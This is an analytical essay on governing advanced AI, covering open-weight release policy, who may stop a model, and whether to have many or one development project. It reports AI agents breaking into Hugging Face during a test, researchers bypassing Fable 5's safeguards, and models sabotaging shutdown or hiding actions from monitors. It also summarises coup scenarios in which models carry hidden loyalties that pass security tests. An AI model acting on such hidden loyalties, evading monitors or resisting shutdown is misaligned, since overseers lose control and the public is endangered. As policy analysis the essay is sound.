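Users can strip out the safeguards that a developer adds after training, so some researchers try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods, which are applied after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

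The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in a request, so a search engine might make up for much of what they never learned. The models were also roughly a hundredth the size of the largest open ones, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. A determined group could also gather more than 300 million tokens. Filtering seems most useful against people with little expertise, who wouldn't know which information to supply.

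It is harder to apply to hacking, because the skills of finding and repairing software flaws are closely related. Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless announced measures to make their advanced models less able to carry out attacks. If these measures work, the models may also become less useful to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. Researchers later used the model for attacks with ease, which suggests that the delay gave little protection beyond those two weeks.

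*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss for harmful uses before releasing it. OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of danger in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it was not a large advance over them.

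This is a better test than checking whether the published version will help, because it examines a model closer to what an attacker could have after some work. Its result is still only a lower bound on the worst case, because other people may find better training methods after the release or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI also chose the danger level and how much effort its own team would spend.

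### DeepSeek's release tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it will release weights, which applies a version of marginal risk. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, though users had saved copies, so it is unclear whether the policy is in force in that form.

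DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, then assigns it to one of three tiers. A model can therefore be in the lowest tier for cyberattacks and the highest for biological weapons.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
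|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, testing without guardrails, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, and the red-line analysis must show a documented safety margin |

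DeepSeek's red lines are levels of danger it considers unacceptable however a model compares with others. It takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers what a model can do, who might misuse it and where it would run. Hosting a model and publishing its weights need separate approvals. DeepSeek also says it will test every candidate for open release without the filters on its servers, which is how a downloader would receive the model.

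Outsiders would have difficulty telling whether DeepSeek was applying its policy strictly or leniently. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and outside experts take part only if invited. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its safety-margin analyses.

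### Small steps and a rising baseline

A rule based on marginal risk has another weakness, even if every company applies it honestly. Each release adds to what people can already do, so the next model is compared with a higher baseline. If each release raises the risk by a tenth, any one of them may look acceptable. In the tracking data discussed earlier, 23 open models set a new record for general ability. After 23 such releases, the risk would be 1.1²³, or nearly nine, times the original risk.

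DeepSeek's L1 tier is vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a company has a model that is at least as good at hacking as Kimi K3 but slightly worse than GLM-5.3. In early August 2026 the model would have been L2. Once Zhipu published GLM-5.3, it would have become L1, and its developer could have skipped the red-line analysis. The L3 boundary also rises as closed models improve, so a model that DeepSeek holds back in January could drop to L2 by the summer without changing. Because any company can raise the baseline, the least cautious one has the most influence over what the others may publish under the standard procedure.

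L1 is defended on the grounds that withholding a model prevents little when people can already download a better one. This is right for a near-identical model, but two models with similar abilities can differ in cost. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs nearly forty times less with DeepSeek V4-Pro than with GLM-5.2, although V4-Pro doesn't get as far. If DeepSeek had published V4-Pro after GLM-5.2, its weaker performance would have pointed to L1, yet attackers could have afforded many more attempts with it. In the earlier formula, s might be lower but a much higher.

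The red lines limit the creep for L2 and L3, provided that DeepSeek does not move them. For L1, the policy's recording requirements could help. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the technology site Zhidongxi, says DeepSeek must record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution when it estimates a risk. A cumulative estimate could show that small increases have added up to a large one. However, the policy as reported sets no cumulative limit at which releases must stop.

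Kapoor and colleagues' original method is less vulnerable because its baseline is a world without open models. Publishing weights does not raise that baseline, although improvements in closed models and other tools do. A regulator could also fix the baseline at a particular date and measure how much risk all later releases together had added. Using the latest baseline shows whether stopping one model would prevent much harm, while using a fixed one shows whether the whole sequence of releases is becoming dangerous.

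### Defence and the balance of power

Defenders use the same models as attackers. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry recommends GLM-5.2 as the first open model with "frontier-like" performance in its field. It also cites a security consultant who describes Russian-language forums where hackers discuss how easily they can get past the model's safeguards.

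Open models give defenders two advantages. A hospital can analyse an intrusion on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company. It can also investigate an attack without a closed model's safeguards treating it as the attacker. How much these advantages reduce total risk is hard to measure, partly because a successful defence leaves little to report.

Holding a copy of a model also protects people against the companies that supply AI. Suppose a business gains $100 a month from using a closed model and would gain $70 from an open one that costs $10 to run. It won't pay more than $40 for the closed model, because the open one would leave it $60 better off. If it pays $20, losing access to the closed model would leave it $20 worse off, rather than $80 if it had no alternative. A government that ordered companies to cut off its critics would likewise do less damage if the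 critics had their own copies and the means to run them.

This kind of protection works well when people need a model that is good enough. It works much less well in a contest, where being ahead matters more than how capable a model is. If a government or company tries to seize power with closed models that can find flaws nobody else can, open models may help its opponents respond faster but still leave them a few months behind. The would-be usurper can use the open models too. Since large-scale use still requires a lot of hardware, publishing weights most helps whoever already has many chips.

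Open weights may also stop providing even this protection when it is most needed. DeepSeek's L3 tier applies when an open release would match the leading closed models. Such a release would do the most to prevent a few companies from having abilities nobody else has, but it might also be the most dangerous. The red-line analysis covers misuse and loss of control, but power concentration is not among DeepSeek's four areas. A company following the policy would therefore estimate the dangers of publishing the weights, but would not have to estimate how much power withholding them would leave with others. DeepSeek does recognize, in its general case for open weights, that they reduce dependence on a single provider.

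### The dispute over policy

The argument intensified in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and some US officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and other companies responded by signing Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI soon signed too, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

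The letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find faults a single company would miss. They also call closed models single points of failure, because anyone could breach or misuse them. They ask the government to widen access to compute, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They want protections tied to real and demonstrated harms, which is a sensible standard for frequent, limited harms such as fraud. But an engineered pandemic would meet that standard only after it had become a catastrophe.

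Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He denied ever having supported a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about criminals and terrorists, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He worries most that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. In his view, it hardly matters whether that government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that it trains in secret.

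Amodei instead supports keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejects the letter's assumption that broad access favours defenders. He fears that in biology it favours attackers, who might work quickly with widely available materials while a defence would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions, and he mentions new training methods that might make open models safer.

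Compulsory tests could still amount to a partial ban. If a regulator tests an open model without guardrails and a closed one with them, the open model will fail more often at the same level of ability. The difference in risk may justify that, but it would also help companies that sell closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, call such scrutiny potential regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, including in China, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible.

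Advocates of stricter limits want developers to prove safety before they publish. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities." *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of access in which developers can release a model more openly if they demonstrate that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can still decide not to publish, and that makes sense when nobody can reverse a release. But it is hard to prove that a model is not dangerous, and a strict standard in one country would not bind developers elsewhere.

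Other critics doubt that anyone can keep these abilities scarce for long. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* for resilience, meaning better protection against attacks whatever tools are used. They also warn that attempts to prevent proliferation would concentrate power and create single points of failure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but expects sophisticated attackers to obtain advanced abilities anyway. It wants institutions to adapt to powerful AI being widely available. Practical measures include patching software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

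Many of these measures would also help against attacks that use closed models or no AI at all, so they are worth having even if open models add little risk. But they take time and money, and the organizations least able to pay for them are often those that an attack would hurt most. Defences against an engineered disease take much longer to prepare than software repairs, so resilience is a weaker reason to publish a model that is dangerous in biology than one that is dangerous in hacking.

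## Who has the authority to start, release and stop

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. The US government, which owned neither the chips nor the weights, had ordered it to cut off foreigners. Owners can also lack authority. A cloud company may have no say in which models its customers train on its chips, and investors can own most of an AI company without being able to choose most of its directors.

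Several people can share authority over one model, because it involves separate decisions: whether to start a training run, use the finished model inside the company, sell access, publish the weights, or switch the model off. A rule that works well for one decision can be dangerous for another.

### Opposite rules for starting and stopping

Suppose three people must all approve a risky training run, and each independently approves 10% of reckless runs and refuses 10% of sensible ones. Together they approve only 0.1% of reckless runs, compared with 10% if one person decides. But they also block 27% of sensible runs (1 − 0.9³), up from 10%.

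The value of the extra approvals depends on how common reckless proposals are and how much harm they would do. If one proposal in a hundred is reckless, three approvers do better than one only when a reckless run would do more than about 170 times as much harm as blocking a sensible one. A possible catastrophe easily meets that threshold, unlike a chatbot that gives rude answers. One manager's approval may be enough for steps the company can reverse.

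Unanimity is a poor rule for stopping a model, so any one of the three should usually be able to stop it alone. If each independently overlooks a real danger 10% of the time, the model keeps running in only one real emergency in a thousand.

But a stop that any one person can order is easy to abuse, for example to hurt a competitor or extract a concession. If each person with this power has a 1% chance of misusing it in any month, the chance of at least one abuse within a year is 30% with three people and 70% with ten. People can also stop a safe model by honest mistake. If three people each raise a false alarm 10% of the time, they would stop a safe model in 27% of the cases they consider, which can do real damage once hospitals or power companies depend on the model.

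One remedy is to separate the emergency stop from the decision to keep the model off. Any one of the three could stop it for three days, say, after which it would restart unless a second person agreed that the danger was real. With the same error rates, and if nobody changes their mind, the group stops 99.9% of real dangers at once and keeps 97.2% of them stopped. It still interrupts a safe model in 27% of cases, but only 2.8% turn into a long stop. Without the time limit, someone who could stop the model and also had to approve its restart could keep it off for good. (All these figures assume independent errors.)

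### What boards and committees can stop

OpenAI's board had about as much formal authority as a board can have. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days later Altman was back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

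A law firm's review later found that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. So nobody knows how the staff would have reacted if the board had stopped a dangerous model and explained why. But the board lost because it needed the employees more than they needed it. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of shares.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a small group, can order the company to halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, but at the time of the change all the Foundation's other directors did. Because of this overlap, the Foundation is a weaker check on the company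 than a second, independent approver would be.

Anthropic gives a similar role to outsiders. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a majority of the directors. If the directors ignored safety, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could replace the chief executive. This would take time, and the trustees can't stop a model themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and one designated safety officer made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to release.

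Companies sometimes bypass their committees. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. Outsiders seldom hear about releases that a committee delayed, so the public record may make committees look weaker than they are. Still, an internal body such as DeepSeek's ethics committee is better at catching honest mistakes than at restraining the executives who appoint it.

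### Seizing power without followers

OpenAI's employees could overrule the board because the company could not run without them. Anyone who wants to seize a country similarly needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems able to do these jobs would let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

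In an invented example, 100 people must know about a plot, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The plot stays secret 0.6% of the time. If obedient AI systems replace all but five of those people, it stays secret 77% of the time. Copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy will obey an illegal order, the others probably will too. A plotter would have to get one model to comply instead of thousands of soldiers. Likewise, a model that reliably refused such orders would refuse them wherever it was used, so whoever trains it has great responsibility.

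The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only the leader. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to themselves into a model, which would pass its security tests, be deployed in the armed forces and later act for them. Or a few people in a company or government could keep for themselves systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use them to gain power until they were strong enough for a coup. In each case, who instructs the systems matters far more than how many data centres they run in.

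Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, and two co-authors propose several checks against AI-enabled coups, a risk he also discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They say companies should enforce rules against using AI for this purpose, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several other parties, so that no group has sole access. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army bought equal numbers of machines from three suppliers and one supplier's model turned out to be disloyal, the loyal machines would outnumber the disloyal ones two to one. This protection would be weaker if the suppliers had trained their models on one another's outputs, because a hidden loyalty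 might spread through those outputs.

The argument assumes that AI can replace people in jobs like soldiering, and that governments hand over those jobs before they build the safeguards. If an army keeps people in its chain of command, they can still refuse orders. Built-in refusals could also go wrong in a constitutional crisis, when both sides may claim to be defending the law and a model that helps neither may benefit whichever side already controls the capital. Sharing the most capable systems also increases the number of people who could misuse or steal them, although giving a legislature or a court its own access is far more limited than publishing the weights.

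Another objection is that a human takeover might at least replace an AI takeover. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper grants that a successful coup of this kind would be some evidence of alignment, since the AI systems would have handed power to the person who gave the orders, but thinks human takeovers would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time, so an attempted coup would make it easier for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. This is a good reason not to treat power concentration and loss of control as alternatives. Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, so the case for worrying about one rests on reasoning about systems that armies and governments have not yet adopted.

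### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a programme in which developers would give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The programme was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal scholar J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress.

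Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

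Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the government withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users over a minor flaw. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its reasons.

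The likely legal basis for the order to Anthropic was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Commerce Department had often used this law to tell companies privately that they needed a licence for particular exports, such as chip-making equipment for certain Chinese buyers. Its order to Anthropic was broader than any it had issued before, and applied to all foreigners, including those living in the United States.

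The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to have its own AI.

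OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it first gave access to a small group of partners. OpenAI received what Axios called a green light for a broad launch on 8 July.

### A check or a new centre of power

Before June, an American company could release a closed model whenever it liked. It now seems to need the administration's agreement as well, and either the company or the administration can stop a model. This is close to the best arrangement for dangerous models, because the administration could block a reckless release that executives had approved under pressure from competitors. Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical, accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate.

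However, every American company now has the same second approver, the administration, so a bad policy affects every frontier model in the country at once, as in a common-cause failure. When companies decide separately, a mistake or an abuse at one of them doesn't affect the others.

Outsiders can't tell what standard the administration applies. It reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June withdrawal arbitrary because the government had used no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), feared that governments would single out companies they disliked. That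 suspicion was hard to dismiss because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary programme as involuntary preapproval in practice.

The administration may also have gained the power to choose who gets a new model first. CNBC reported in July that the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same article, republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases.

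The power to choose who receives a model can give some people an advantage over others, whereas a veto keeps the model from everybody. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. This is a small version of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. AI companies could also favour some recipients, but there are several companies and none controls a military.

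The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Because it relies on developers' cooperation, it was never suited to Chinese companies such as Moonshot. It therefore adds a check against reckless releases by a handful of American companies but does little about the misuse of open-weight models. It also moves a good deal of power from several companies to one administration.

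Published standards and quick court review would reduce that last effect without removing the check. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, if a law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

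### A stop power written into law

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to cut off users or shut a model down. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to do both. Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to find that a serious incident had occurred, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary would also have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block the order.

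A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, and Congress would receive a report on every order. Emergencies call for this kind of quick stop with later review, but the bill sets no date on which an order expires, so a mistaken stop could last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court blocked it.

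Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticizes lawmakers for leaving it unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill makes clear who would use it but is much vaguer about when. One ground for an order is that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe a trivial malfunction as well as a catastrophe. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the reach of this power would depend greatly on how strictly the courts applied that requirement.

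The bill would apply only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that a company offers to outside customers, with at least $500 million in revenue from them in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. A model that a company kept for its own use would also be exempt, however capable, and exclusive access would start with such a model.

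Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to disobey for a while, although the government could also sue. The Secretary could not switch off copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

As of late November 2026 the bill was still in committee. As introduced, a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and one of the rival bill's sponsors has since proposed something similar. If states could add rules, a lax federal government would matter less, but the strictest large state might set the rules for the whole country.

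### The dispute inside Bittensor

Blockchain networks such as Bittensor, where Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, are supposed to have no such authority. On 9 April 2026 Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor and called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Three people jointly hold the keys for upgrading the network's software. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare claimed that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked.

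Dare accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending the newly issued tokens that paid for its projects, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and conspicuously selling tokens during disputes to pressure the company.

Steeves replied the next day that he had no ability to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three projects because the projects were not running, and that the sales had changed their payments as anyone's trades do. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did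 not respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrades.

The two accounts don't settle who was right. But even if Steeves's account is accurate, a rich investor can reduce a project's income by selling its tokens, without any special privilege. Wealth can therefore give someone authority even when every machine has a different owner. The three keys also protect the network only if their holders decide independently, because one person makes the decisions if the other two always follow.

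Covenant could at least leave with its team and methods, though not with the network. Its departure sent Bittensor's token from $338 to $285 within two hours. Steeves responded by proposing that a project's ownership depend on how long its team commits to keeping its tokens locked up. Investors would then see in advance that a team was preparing to leave and could back another one. This would make sudden departures harder, but it would not change who holds the three keys.

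## How many organizations build advanced AI

Even perfect checks inside one company don't apply to the model a competitor is training. Only a handful of organizations can train a frontier model, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Some people want to merge them into fewer projects, or even one, so that no developer has to race a competitor. Others think having several competing developers is the best protection against any one of them gaining too much power.

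### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome depends only on that team's AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

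A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping some precautions, but if µ is large, capability nearly always decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and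 its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). (If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.)

When µ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

Information changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

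| Setting | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 4, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| µ = 4, e = 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, but it can lower the risk at higher values of µ. If each team knows only its own capability, with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

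Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners on safety gains little. Keeping capabilities secret would also lower the risk in most settings, though they warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. That drawback matters for any agreement to slow down, because the parties must be able to see whether the others are keeping it.

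Nobody can measure µ or e, so the model is more useful for predicting whether a change raises or lowers the risk than for estimating how large the risk is. In the model, a team without competitors has no reason to cut corners and full precautions always work, so it omits the risk that a sole developer takes full precautions and still causes a catastrophe.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the winner alone determines the outcome. Suppose instead that every team finishes and that any of their systems could independently cause a disaster. At the same safety levels as before, the risk would be 75% with two teams (1 − 0.5²) and more than 99.9% with five (1 − 0.2⁵). But teams that expect several winners have less reason to take risks to finish first, so they might choose higher safety levels. The model can't be used to determine whether this would outweigh the added risk.

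The teams in the model also choose only once, but real companies train one system after another and can learn from accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Should the West have one project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines how merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project would affect racing, power concentration and information security, compared with having several projects. AGI means AI that can do essentially any mental work as well as people can, and "Western" in practice mostly means American.

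A single Western project would have no Western competitors to race against. Forethought thinks this might reduce racing only modestly, since teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reason to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

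The effect of a single American project on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling everyone's chips might increase the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had created it to beat China, slowing down would be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

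Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing such as a hidden loyalty in its models. It would probably work more closely with the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply. A law could require it to share access and limit its actions, but the project's leaders or the government could later drop those rules. Competing companies, by contrast, have to keep selling good products to survive.

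A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it might attract earlier and more determined attacks. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be as exposed as several small ones. One reader of the essay gave a hypothetical example in which attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, they might put less effort into each, lowering the chance to 33% per project, but the chance of at least one successful theft would rise to 70%.

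Whether a merged project is more likely than separate projects to have its model stolen depends on whether we compare them at the same date or at the same level of ability. A merged project may be a bigger target by 2028, say, simply because its model is better. But a thief should want two equally capable models about equally, whoever made them. At the same level of ability, the single project therefore looks safer because it is better guarded, unless the merger itself convinces China that AGI is worth almost any effort or risk to steal.

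Forethought concludes that the overall effect is very unclear, but that a single project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends partly on Forethought's estimate that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for even a small reduction in racing. Forethought also argues that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. This seems right, but it gives little guidance to a government that doesn't know how well a project would be run.

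### Another draw from the urn

A commenter on the essay told Davidson and Hadshar that they had overlooked a danger that would exist even without racing. The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. Each extra project means more draws, and one misaligned system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The commenter wants a single, tightly controlled process that examines each system and uses the aligned ones for safety research before anyone builds another.

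This argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If aligned systems could reliably contain a misaligned one, humanity could survive its development. The commenter thinks aligned systems could not do this, because people die easily, terrorists often succeed, and engineered pandemics seem to favour the attacker. In this view, an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would provide very little protection.

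Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that she worries more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further and suggested that one good project might save the rest by finding and sharing an alignment method, showing by experiment that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, or proving that a careful company can compete.

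Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of solving alignment. With five projects, the chance that at least one finds a solution is 92%, but the chance that all five do is 1%. Five projects are much better than one if the first solution spreads to everyone in time, and much worse if every project has to find its own. If they all use similar methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the number of projects matters less.

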